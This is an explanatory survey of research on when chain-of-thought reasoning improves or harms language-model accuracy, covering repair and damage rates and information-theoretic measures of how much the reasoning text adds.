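# When Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Language Models: Information Gain versus Added Errors

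## Chain-of-thought reasoning and its mixed effects

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. It can answer a question immediately or write out its working first. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, or simply the reasoning text. It often improves the answer, and the improvement can be very large on mathematics problems. On some other questions, it makes the same model slightly less accurate, and on many it hardly changes accuracy.

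Researchers explain this mixed record in two ways. Reasoning text can supply useful information, such as a recalled fact or an intermediate sum, that the model uses in its answer. It can also contain mistakes that carry over into the answer.

### How a model gets from question to answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses the question and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning itself as repeated next-token prediction.

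The mathematics is short. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, write the probability of a whole output o, given a question x, as a product over its tokens:

P(o | x) = P(o₁ | x) × P(o₂ | x, o₁) × P(o₃ | x, o₁, o₂) × …

The model generates the final answer after the reasoning, so the probabilities of the answer's tokens depend on both the question and the reasoning text. The formula for these probabilities treats correct and false intermediate steps the same way.

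### Direct answers, prompted reasoning and thinking mode

A direct answer has no reasoning text before it. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a study of factual recall, the direct-answer prompt asks for "a single entity, as concise as possible". The chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to think step by step, recall the relevant facts carefully and only then state a final answer.

Chain-of-thought reasoning began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few worked solutions before each new question. One question described a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers, but when they showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the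 technique more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models in the study. On problems with a single arithmetic step, accuracy rose very little or fell. Wei and colleagues also warned that the technique does not guarantee correct reasoning.

Later in 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues) reported similarly mixed results from a simpler prompt, which replaced the worked examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". The accuracy of an early OpenAI model rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the measured effect depended on the phrase used to extract the final answer. Reasoning raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with one phrase but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with another. Accuracy with reasoning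 was similar under both phrases, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from using a phrase that worked poorly for direct answers.

Current models do not need such prompts, because their developers train them to write out their reasoning in a thinking mode. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an influential training method based on reinforcement learning. The training program samples several solutions to a problem, scores them, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring solutions more likely. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained with the least human guidance, the score gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to placing the reasoning between designated markers. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the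 reasoning grew steadily longer even though the score did not reward length.

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describe the dominant training recipe as reinforcement learning combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. They list hallucination (plausible but false content) and overthinking among the recipe's side effects. Rewarding final answers allows both. For example, a false statement in the middle of the text does not lower the reward if the final answer is correct.

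### Hybrid models and what the switch isolates

A hybrid model can answer with thinking mode on or off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains how Alibaba's Qwen team built one. The team first trained the model to reason, then continued training on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning text. A flag in the prompt sets the mode. The examples without reasoning contain an empty reasoning block, so a developer can switch thinking off by inserting an empty block before the model answers.

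Thinking raised the largest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 40.1% to 85.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 89.2% to 92.7% on MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its score on Arena-Hard, which measures how well replies to general requests match human preferences, fell from 96.1 to 95.6.

Comparing a model with thinking on and off is cleaner than comparing a reasoning model with a different model, because two models can differ in size, training data and stored facts, any of which could produce a gap. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of astronomical classification, leaves Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash out of its paired comparison for this reason. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) likewise excludes OLMo 3.1, whose thinking and ordinary versions have separate weights (the numerical parameters set by training). Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking to Recall* that a hybrid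 model has the same stored knowledge in both modes. If a fact appears only when thinking is on, the model had already stored it but failed to produce it directly.

Switching thinking on or off can itself affect accuracy, even when the model writes no reasoning. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) gave several recent open models the thinking prompt with an empty thought. Where that prompt differed from the ordinary one by a flag or a line about effort, accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than with thinking off. Gekhman and colleagues worry about a similar bias in the opposite direction, because training may have given a model more practice with thinking on.

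Switching thinking off also does not ensure a direct answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models and used another model to judge whether the text before each answer contained an actual inference. With thinking off, they found inferences in 5.15% of replies to yes-or-no questions, 45.57% of replies to multiple-choice questions and 99.69% of replies to open-ended mathematics problems. A strict instruction to give only the answer lowered accuracy on the open-ended problems by about 15 percentage points, averaged over the five models that allow thinking to be fully disabled. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) similarly reports that, with thinking off, Qwen3-4B still wrote about 1,000 tokens per problem on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with about 4,700 with thinking on. On mathematics, then, an on/off comparison often compares long reasoning with short reasoning,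 and it probably understates the gain from reasoning over answering directly.

Limits on output length can distort results much more. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) capped Qwen3-8B at 256 tokens on GSM8K and found 87.5% accuracy without thinking and 18.0% with it. The cap cut off 98.6% of the thinking responses, and all those that finished were correct. This is why *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) treats a comparison of the two modes as meaningful only if both produce gradable answers at similar rates.

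### Kinds of question answering

The benefit of reasoning depends on where the model must get the answer. In closed-book factual questions, such as those in SimpleQA and TriviaQA, the model is given only the question and must recall the answer from its weights. Reasoning can help the model recall related facts, but it doesn't give the model access to outside sources.

When a question is about a supplied text, the evidence is already in the prompt, and the hard part is finding and combining it. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested whether models could find the record at a given position in a long input. With thinking turned on, accuracy rose from 13.00% to 97.67% for a Qwen model and from 26.33% to 78.00% for a Gemma model. The two modes also differed in their instructions and length limits, but the gains are so large that writing out the search almost certainly helped.

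On a multiple-choice question, a model can compare or eliminate options, and guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice mathematics exam questions in other formats and tested Qwen3-32B on each version with thinking off. Accuracy was 77.8% with options, 78.9% when the model only had to judge a proposed answer, and 52.6% when it had to produce the answer itself. The format alone can therefore change the baseline accuracy that reasoning has to improve on.

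Multi-step problems, such as those in GSM8K and the AIME, require intermediate results that the question does not state. Chain-of-thought reasoning helps mainly in mathematics and logic, where such problems are common. Many exam questions are both multiple-choice and multi-step, so the two categories overlap.

### The two accounts at their strongest

According to the information account, reasoning lets a model reach answers it would almost never give directly. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but any partial result or related fact it writes down becomes input for every later step, which can make a very unlikely answer likely. Multi-step arithmetic is the obvious example, but the most impressive support for this account comes from questions that require no working out. Gekhman and colleagues tested hybrid models on factual questions, most of which called for a single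 fact. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, nearly doubling it in some cases.

The error account starts from the fact that reasoning on a closed-book question brings in no outside evidence. Every statement comes from the same weights that produced the direct answer, and each one is another chance to make a mistake. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model was asked which country administers Christmas Island. With thinking off, it correctly answered Australia. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) identifies a related failure. In some cases, the model would have answered correctly had it stopped reasoning earlier, but the text it wrote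 afterwards led it to a wrong answer, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the error.

Both accounts can be true, even for one model on one dataset. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with and without thinking, and found that thinking corrected wrong answers on 11.74% of all questions and made correct answers wrong on 7.50%. They treat thinking as a "residual" added to the model's direct answer, which helps on some questions and harms on others. Gekhman and colleagues, whose results provide much of the evidence for the information account, also found that false facts in the reasoning text make a false final answer more likely. Researchers still disagree about how large each effect is and on which questions it occurs.

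### Repair, damage and the break-even point

Simple bookkeeping connects the two effects to overall accuracy. Let a be the share of questions that a model gets right when it answers directly. The repair rate R is the share of its wrong direct answers that become right with reasoning. The damage rate D is the share of its right direct answers that become wrong. With reasoning, the model keeps a(1 − D) of the questions and gains (1 − a)R, so the change in accuracy is

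net effect = (1 − a)R − aD.

Reasoning helps when this quantity is positive, which happens when a is below R/(R + D). That value is the break-even accuracy.

A hypothetical model with R = 0.30 and D = 0.10 answers 1,000 questions from each of three tests. Its break-even accuracy is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

| Direct accuracy | Answers repaired | Answers damaged | Accuracy with reasoning | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
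| 0.60 | 120 | 60 | 0.66 | +6 points |
| 0.75 | 75 | 75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 80 | 0.78 | −2 points |

Reasoning is just as reliable in the last row as in the first. It is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right answer wrong. It still lowers accuracy on the easiest test, because so many answers are already right that it introduces more errors than it corrects.

The TriviaQA shares from Wang and colleagues are the equation's terms (1 − a)R and aD, rather than R and D themselves. The shares differ by 4.24 points, which matches the rise in accuracy from 52.18% to 56.42% in the same experiment.

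Average accuracy alone is not enough to determine R and D. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had models predict the answers of individual survey respondents, and thinking moved accuracy by at most 2 points. Thinking may have changed few predictions, or it may have changed many, with corrections and new errors nearly cancelling out. Telling these apart requires comparing the answers to each question with and without thinking. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) has a suitable design, with thinking and non-thinking responses to the same 2,415 prompts.

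Even then, some of the changes will be due to chance. Suppose a model has the same probability p of answering each question correctly with or without reasoning, and its two answers to each question are independent. Then R equals p and D equals 1 − p. Both rates look substantial, although the net effect is zero.

The equation always holds because it only counts the same answers in two ways. Using R and D measured on one set of questions to make predictions about another works only if both rates stay roughly constant, which is doubtful. The questions a model still gets wrong on an easy test may be unusually hard to repair, and a change of format can alter how often a lucky guess counts as a repair. Fixed rates also imply that reasoning helps less as direct accuracy rises. *AstroAlertBench* reports the opposite pattern across models. Three of the largest gained 7 to 12 points, and among the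 models that could use thinking at all, stronger ones gained more. If the stronger models also had higher direct accuracy, then R, D or both must have differed between models.

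## What it means for reasoning to add information, and how the gain is measured

Repair and damage rates measure how often reasoning changes a model's answers, but not what in the reasoning text changes them. To test whether reasoning helps by supplying information, researchers need to measure that information. Most use measures from information theory, the mathematical study of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon began in the 1940s. These measures share a vocabulary but track different things. One tracks the probability of the correct answer, another tracks how spread out the model's probabilities are across possible answers, and a third tracks the link between the reasoning text and the question.

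### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If an answer Y can take several values y, each with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Entropy is measured in bits. Four equally likely options have an entropy of 2 bits, and an answer that is certain has an entropy of zero. The surprisal of a value y is −log₂ p(y), which is large when the value is unlikely. Entropy is the average surprisal.

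Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference that knowing X makes:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

A hint that rules out two of four equally likely options lowers the entropy of the answer from 2 bits to 1, so it carries 1 bit of information about the answer. A particular hint can leave an ideal reasoner less certain, but mutual information is the average reduction in entropy over all possible hints, which is never negative.

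For a question Q, a chain of thought C and a correct answer Y, the natural quantity is

I(Y; C | Q) = H(Y | Q) − H(Y | Q, C).

This is the amount by which the reasoning text reduces uncertainty about the correct answer for someone who already has the question.

### Why the strict gain is zero

A model produces its reasoning text from the question, its weights W and the random draws of the sampling procedure. The draws have no connection with the correct answer. Someone with the question, the weights and unlimited computing power could therefore have worked out in advance everything in the text that bears on the answer, which means that

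I(Y; C | Q, W) = 0.

The data-processing inequality states that no computation on a piece of data can increase its mutual information with anything else. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies this to language models and concludes that a model's output can carry no more information about the truth than its input does. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves a version for chain of thought in the diagnosis of students' algebra mistakes, where the same wrong answer can fit more than one misconception. If a model reasons only from the problem and the student's answer, its text adds no information about which misconception the student has, though a new response from the student could. The paper adds that the proof does not imply that longer reasoning makes a model overconfident, which has to be tested by experiment.

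An arithmetic question such as "What is 17 × 24?" determines its answer, so the conditional entropy H(Y | Q) is already zero and no text can lower it. Models still do much better on such problems when they write out the working. Shannon's measure doesn't capture this benefit because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power.

The zero also depends on who reads the text. A reader without the weights can learn stored facts from it, and so can a second model with different weights. This matters for *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which uses I(Y; C | X) to explain when reasoning helps a model write programs (X is the task description and Y the correct program). The paper tests six models with 7 billion to 480 billion parameters on six sets of Python tasks and one set covering 12 programming languages. It uses token counts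 and the share of programs that passed every test at the first attempt as stand-ins for the mutual information, which it never estimates.

In most of the study's conditions, another model supplied the reasoning. Structured plans from GPT-5-Mini raised the pass rate by 5–12% on average, and reached 85–95% of the accuracy of much longer reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 with about a tenth of the tokens. When the coding model wrote its own reasoning after a "Let's think step by step" prompt, its accuracy often fell. With the same template, plans from GPT-5-Mini beat plans from a 7-billion-parameter model by 7.5%, and poor plans could make accuracy lower than it was with no plan. The results fit the idea that a stronger model's text brings in outside information. They provide much less evidence about what a model gains from its own text, which is what the puzzle concerns.

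### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, resolve the puzzle by replacing the ideal reader with a limited one. They start from a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as all neural networks of a certain design. If f[x](y) is the probability that a predictor f gives to y after seeing x, the uncertainty left to this reader is the smallest average surprisal that any predictor in the set can achieve:

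H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y).

Usable information is again a difference, where ∅ stands for no input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can increase the quantity. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted encrypted message. For a reader with unlimited computing power, the encrypted and decrypted versions carry the same information about the sender's plans. A reader who cannot break the cipher learns almost nothing from the encrypted version and a great deal from the decrypted one, although decryption adds no outside facts.

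Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, argues that there is no violation because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality holds for Shannon information but not for usable information.

A language model answering a question is a limited reader of this kind. Writing that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 turns 17 × 24 into an easy addition, and writing down a recalled fact can make it usable in the same way. The order of the text may matter too. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which presents a later theory of information for observers with limited computing time, reports that the same chess data is harder for a model to predict in reverse order, even though its Shannon entropy is the same in both directions.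 If the same holds for chains of thought, two with identical contents in a different order could differ in usefulness.

Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, is never negative. They require V to include predictors that ignore the input, so a reader can always discard unhelpful text. This guarantee has two limits for chain of thought. First, it covers only the average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the corresponding measure for a single case is negative when the model would have predicted better without the input. Second, a language model has fixed weights and cannot choose the best predictor for each situation. Its reasoning text enters the computation whether or not it helps, so even the average gain can be negative. Jin and colleagues suggest that hallucinated reasoning may increase H(Y | X, C). On average, extra text can increase a fixed model's prediction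 error but not Shannon's conditional entropy.

### Scoring each step against an answer

In *RECEVAL*, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to apply usable information to reasoning, scoring each step by how much easier it made the answer to predict. They trained one model to predict the answer from the steps up to and including the current one and another to predict it without the current step, then took the difference in log-probability. They tested the score on chains of deductions into which they had inserted a repetition, a paraphrase or an irrelevant sentence. Its correlation with these flaws was between 0.66 and 0.68 (1 is perfect). The best earlier metrics did better on verbatim repetition (0.83) but worse on irrelevant sentences (0.54). Every step had a positive score in 72.7% of the human-written chains, compared with 35–39% of the chains with an inserted flaw.

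Prasad and colleagues measured progress towards the answer the chain gave, which was sometimes wrong. A false step that leads to a false conclusion can therefore score well, so they assessed correctness separately. When a small model sampled 20 solutions to each GSM8K problem, choosing among them by informativeness raised accuracy from 17.3% to 18.7%. Choosing by correctness raised it to 19.6%, and using both raised it to 20.5%.

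Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, measure progress towards the correct answer instead. If Xⱼ is the model's text up to step j, the gain from that step is

gainⱼ = log p(Y | Xⱼ) − log p(Y | Xⱼ₋₁),

where Y is the correct answer. They estimate the probabilities with a separate "supervisor" model, which they train to predict the correct answer from partial reasoning. Their theory assumes that each correct step brings useful information. Once a model reaches an operation that it never learned, its text departs from the correct path and later steps add nothing.

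They compared this score with two methods that look for faulty steps using the correctness of the final answer. An outcome reward model is a classifier that reads a partial solution and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Math-Shepherd completes the solution several times from each step and counts the correct results. Both can flag the wrong step. In one test, Llama-3-8B received two numbers x and y below 100,000 and had to compute 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. Its success rates on the three steps were 80%, 98% and 42%. Its additions failed mostly when one number was large and the other small, so the classifier could predict failure from the prompt alone. The classifier gave the same average probability of success, 0.24, after every step. The gain was 0.67 on the first step, 0.24 on the second and 0.027 on the third, where most of the errors occurred.

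Ton and colleagues ran three other tests. The first used simulated models that transformed lists of five integers. In the hardest case, the error depended on the result of the previous step. For the second, they had GPT-4 solve GSM8K problems while deliberately getting every multiplication wrong, and they selected the solutions so that correct subtractions appeared only in those with wrong answers. The third used PRM800K, a collection of solutions to competition problems in which people had labelled each step.

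| Test | Average gain, sound steps | Average gain, faulty steps | Faulty steps caught | Sound steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated model, hardest case | – | – | 98% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B arithmetic | 0.67 and 0.24 | 0.027 | about half | 2% |
| GSM8K, faulty multiplication | 0.99 to 1.06 | 0.026 | 95% | 62% |
| PRM800K | 0.168 | 0.058 | 84% | 37% |

Average gains separate sound from faulty steps well, but the gains for individual steps are much noisier. In the GSM8K test, the method wrongly flagged most of the sound steps even though subtraction had an average gain of 1.06. On PRM800K, the method classified 74% of steps correctly, compared with 69% for the outcome reward model. That model caught only 55% of the faulty steps but wrongly flagged only 18% of the sound ones.

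A low gain can also have more than one cause. A correct step can add little because the supervisor had already inferred the result, and Prasad and colleagues used low scores to find this kind of repetition. On PRM800K, steps that people labelled neutral had an average gain of −0.011, lower than the average for wrong steps.

Ton and colleagues call their quantity conditional mutual information, but their method estimates how much information a particular supervisor can use. In the arithmetic test, the prompt fixed the answer, so the true mutual information was zero at every step. The measured 0.67 can only reflect what the supervisor was able to use. The average on PRM800K was negative, which is also impossible for true mutual information. A stronger or weaker supervisor could give different values.

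### Becoming certain and becoming correct

*Think or Not?* (2025) keeps two measures apart. After each paragraph of reasoning, the experimenters added a prompt for the final answer and read off the model's probability for each candidate. The entropy over the candidates after step i is

Hᵢ = −Σ P(a | Q, s₁…sᵢ) log P(a | Q, s₁…sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the candidate answers a, and s₁…sᵢ are the steps so far. The ordinary information gain is the fall in entropy, Hᵢ₋₁ − Hᵢ. The targeted gain concerns only the correct answer c:

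targeted gain = log P(c | Q, s₁…sᵢ) − log P(c | Q, s₁…sᵢ₋₁).

The paper prints this second formula with the sign reversed. In the form above, a positive value means the correct answer has become more likely.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose a model chooses among four options, the first of which is correct, and a reasoning step changes its probabilities as follows.

| | Option 1 (correct) | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Entropy |
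|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.85 bits |
| After the step | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.02 bits |

The entropy falls by about 0.82 bits, so the step was informative by the first measure. The targeted gain, however, is log₂(0.10/0.40), or −2 bits, because the model has become more certain while switching from the correct answer to a wrong one. If the change were reversed, the entropy would rise and the targeted gain would be +2 bits. This can happen when a model becomes less confident in a wrong answer.

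How often the measures agree depends on the model and the task. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves that falling entropy does not by itself imply progress towards the truth. It also follows 16 models through their reasoning and correlates the entropy over answers with the surprisal of the correct one. A positive correlation means that as a model becomes more certain, it also tends to give the correct answer a higher probability. On GSM8K, the correlation was −0.32 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only to continue text, and 0.76 for the version also trained to follow instructions. On harder algebra problems from the MATH benchmark, it was negative for nine of the 16 models. For a DeepSeek model trained to reason, it was 0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on the MATH problems. Training on correct solutions seems to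 align certainty with correctness, but only on problems within the model's ability.

*Think or Not?* examined five models on six benchmarks. When QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, answered correctly, its entropy usually fell and its confidence in the correct answer rose as it reasoned. It was also more confident on these questions before it wrote anything, so part of the difference between reasoning that led to correct answers and reasoning that led to wrong ones came from the questions. On CommonsenseQA, the model ended with more confidence in the correct answer when it skipped the long reasoning. On ProntoQA, a test of yes-or-no deductions, entropy rose and then fell.

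The paper also tests a rule that stops the reasoning once entropy drops below a threshold. QwQ-32B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 85.27% to 86.68%, while its average output fell from 606 tokens to 263. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy rose from 70.67% to 71.33% with less than a third of the tokens. That is one more correct answer in 150 attempts, so the main benefit there was using fewer tokens. But a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen lost 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and a threshold that was too loose cut accuracy on ProntoQA from 99.96% to 71.60%. The rule doesn't require the correct answer, but this also means it can stop the reasoning when the model is confident and wrong.

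One result seems to count against targeted gain. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (Guo, 2025) used Qwen3-8B to measure uncertainty, as entropy, after each step of solutions to MATH problems by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B. Entropy fell steadily in solutions that reached the correct answer and stayed higher in those that did not. The log-probability of the true answer did not separate the two groups and was often higher in the wrong solutions.

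Differences in method could explain much of this. Qwen3-8B was not specially trained to predict answers, unlike the supervisor that Ton and colleagues used. Guo also fed it the true answer token by token and averaged over the tokens, so it often had to complete a number whose first digits it had already seen. The comparison was also between different problems, and some answers are easier to complete than others. Still, the result shows that targeted gain is reliable only if the probabilities used to calculate it are reliable.

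### Comparing the reasoning text with the question

The third measure does not involve an answer at all. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, set out to explain why reasoning helps on some tasks and not on others. They tested Mistral-7B, Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on nine datasets: three of mathematics (GSMIC, GSM8K and AQuA), three of logic (ProofWriter, FOLIO and ProntoQA) and three of everyday knowledge (WinoGrande, SocialIQA and ECQA). Reasoning raised accuracy most in mathematics and least on everyday knowledge. They define the information gain of a chain of thought as

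IG = H(C) − H(C | Q),

which is the amount by which the question reduces uncertainty about the reasoning text. It was lowest in mathematics and highest on everyday knowledge. Li and colleagues read a low value as a sign that the text adds material that the question does not contain, and they conclude that reasoning helps when it adds more.

The measure cannot support this reading. A text of random words unrelated to the question has a value of zero, because knowing the question does not help predict the text, yet on the proposed reading it would add a great deal. The reading also fails when the value is high. Suppose that a question asks for the capital of Australia and the reasoning text begins with "Canberra". That word is nearly certain given the question and very unlikely without it, so the value is high. On the proposed reading, the text would add little, although it supplies the fact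 missing from the question.

With the weights fixed, a model's texts for the same question can differ only because of random sampling. H(C | Q) therefore measures this randomness, and a large value lowers the gain. Gains in mathematics may also be low because calculations are self-contained. After "3 + 9 =", a model can predict "12" with or without the question, so the calculation adds little to the gain.

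Li and colleagues' entropy estimate has a further problem. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over every token the model could have written, but their formula sums only over the tokens it did write. Since −p log p is close to zero when p is close to 0 or 1, very surprising and very predictable tokens both contribute almost nothing. If the question raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the token becomes 50 times more likely, but the formula gives 0.07 − 0.50 = −0.43 bits, as though the question had made the text harder to predict.

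Other evidence suggests that new or surprising text is a poor guide to good reasoning. *The Density of Thought* (2026) examined how much hard-to-predict content each step contains. The amount helped distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning, but whether correct reasoning contained more or less of it depended on how the model had been trained.

Li and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign of added material in one part of the paper, but later as a sign of missing material. They checked 50 texts and answers by hand for each of six datasets and found that, on logic problems, Llama3.1-8B often reached a correct answer after incorrect reasoning (17 cases on ProntoQA and 7 on ProofWriter). These texts had lower values than others, which Li and colleagues attribute to premises that the text had left out. When they traced which parts of the input most influenced the answer, the missing premises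 ranked high, so the model had apparently used them directly from the question.

Their method for improving reasoning, QUIRE, first has the model produce a provisional answer, then finds the three statements in the question that most influenced it. It adds each statement as a hint to a separate prompt, generates a chain of thought from each prompt, and takes a vote in which chains with a higher IG count for more. With Llama3.1-8B, accuracy on ProofWriter was 63.0%, against 60.6% for an ordinary vote among three chains. On ProntoQA it was 95.0%, against 93.2%. Weighting the vote by IG contributed only 0.2 percentage points on ProofWriter and 0.7 on ProntoQA.

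The weighting seemed to matter far more for Gemma2-9B, adding 6.5 points on ProofWriter and 18 on ProntoQA. However, an ordinary vote reduced that model's accuracy on ProofWriter from 65.0% to 31.0%. Voting should not normally lower accuracy that much, so the large gains may partly reflect a fault in the baseline. QUIRE also scored 65.0% on ProofWriter, the same as a single chain of thought.

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly each part of the reasoning text influenced the answer, by tracing the effect of input words on output probabilities. In GSM8K the influence grew towards the end of the text, and in ECQA it stayed level. Tasks with a steeper rise benefited more from reasoning. This fits the idea that reasoning in arithmetic produces intermediate results that the answer then uses. But the influence would also rise if the last line of a calculation stated the answer and the model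 copied it.

### Difficulty and regression to the mean

Li and colleagues found that reasoning helps more on harder questions. They sampled ten direct answers to each question, averaged the accuracy over all the models and sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty. The hardest level contained questions with an accuracy below 10%, and the easiest contained those above 80%. Reasoning helped considerably at the two hardest levels but made little difference or did harm at the easiest. Most of the mathematics questions were hard and most of the everyday-knowledge questions were easy, which would explain the contrast between the tasks.

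Sorting questions by direct accuracy can produce such a pattern by chance, through regression to the mean. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right, with or without reasoning. If it answers each question ten times without reasoning, it will be right at least eight times on about one question in 18. These questions will look easy, and when the model answers them again with reasoning, its accuracy will seem to drop from more than 80% to 50%. Its accuracy will seem to rise by as much on the questions it first got right at most twice.

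The study limits the problem by averaging over 40 attempts per question, ten from each of four models. A question with a true accuracy of 20% would land in the hardest level only about 3% of the time. Luck on that scale cannot explain the large improvements in mathematics. The small losses on easy questions are less certain, because Li and colleagues do not describe collecting new direct answers for the comparison. Sorting the questions by half of the direct answers and using the other half as the baseline would remove the bias.

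Even then, part of the pattern would follow from the break-even arithmetic. A model with the same repair and damage rates at every difficulty level would still show larger net gains on harder questions.

The direct answers may also contain reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) report in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this. They compared direct answers that a model gave on request with answers that they began for the model and cut off after a few words. For the most accurate of their 36 models, chain of thought scored 2.7 points higher than the requested answers and 16.0 points higher than the forced ones. The model may therefore have already worked out the answers to some questions in an "easy" group in writing.

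### Gain and noise as two signs of one quantity

Of the three measures, only the change in the log-probability of the correct answer can register both help and harm. It also adds up neatly. The targeted gains of all the steps sum to

log P(c | Q, C) − log P(c | Q),

the difference between the model's confidence in the correct answer after the whole text and before it. The information account and the error account then describe the positive and negative terms of a single sum. If one step raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 and the next lowers it to 0.4, the first contributes +2 bits, the second −1 bit and the text as a whole +1 bit.

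The total information gain does not depend on where one step ends and the next begins, but its division into gain and noise does. If a negative step and a larger positive step next to it are counted as one, the noise no longer shows up in the measurement. Negative steps are also not always mistakes. A model may explore a wrong approach and then abandon it, and Ton and colleagues expect its gains to fall during the exploration and recover afterward.

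Targeted gain also differs from the net effect on accuracy. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.08, the gain is 3 bits, but the model's answer will rarely change. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss is only 0.06 bits, but a right answer can become a wrong one. On a test with one question of each kind, the average gain would be about +1.5 bits even if the number of correct answers fell from one to none. The calculation also requires the correct answer, so it can be used to explain a result afterwards but not, by itself, to predict which questions reasoning will help.

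## How reasoning helps a model recall stored facts

Reasoning improves answers to many questions that call for a single fact, such as "Who is the author of this book?" Intermediate results can explain why reasoning helps with arithmetic, but these questions have none. The experiments below suggest that models store many facts during training that they cannot reliably produce when asked directly, and that reasoning helps them recall these facts.

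### Answers that a model rarely gives directly

Gekhman and colleagues tested three hybrid models, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, on two sets of 1,000 questions. The first, SimpleQA-Verified, is a corrected selection of difficult factual questions, 903 of which need only one fact. The second, from EntityQuestions, uses four templates: who wrote a work, whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, and which music label represents an artist. Each template has many possible answers, so lucky guesses are rare.

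The main measure was pass@k. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer on a single attempt from 0.1% to 2%. That is a gain of less than 2 points, but pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct, rises from about 10% to 87%. Large values of k therefore reveal improvements in answers that are still unlikely on any one attempt. In the experiment, the gain in pass@k from reasoning often grew with k. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning favours answers that were already fairly likely and also lets the model produce some answers that it would almost never have given otherwise.

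They summarise each comparison in one number, Ω, which is a weighted average of the relative improvement in pass@k:

Ω = Σ k × [(pass@k with thinking − pass@k without) / pass@k without] ÷ Σ k,

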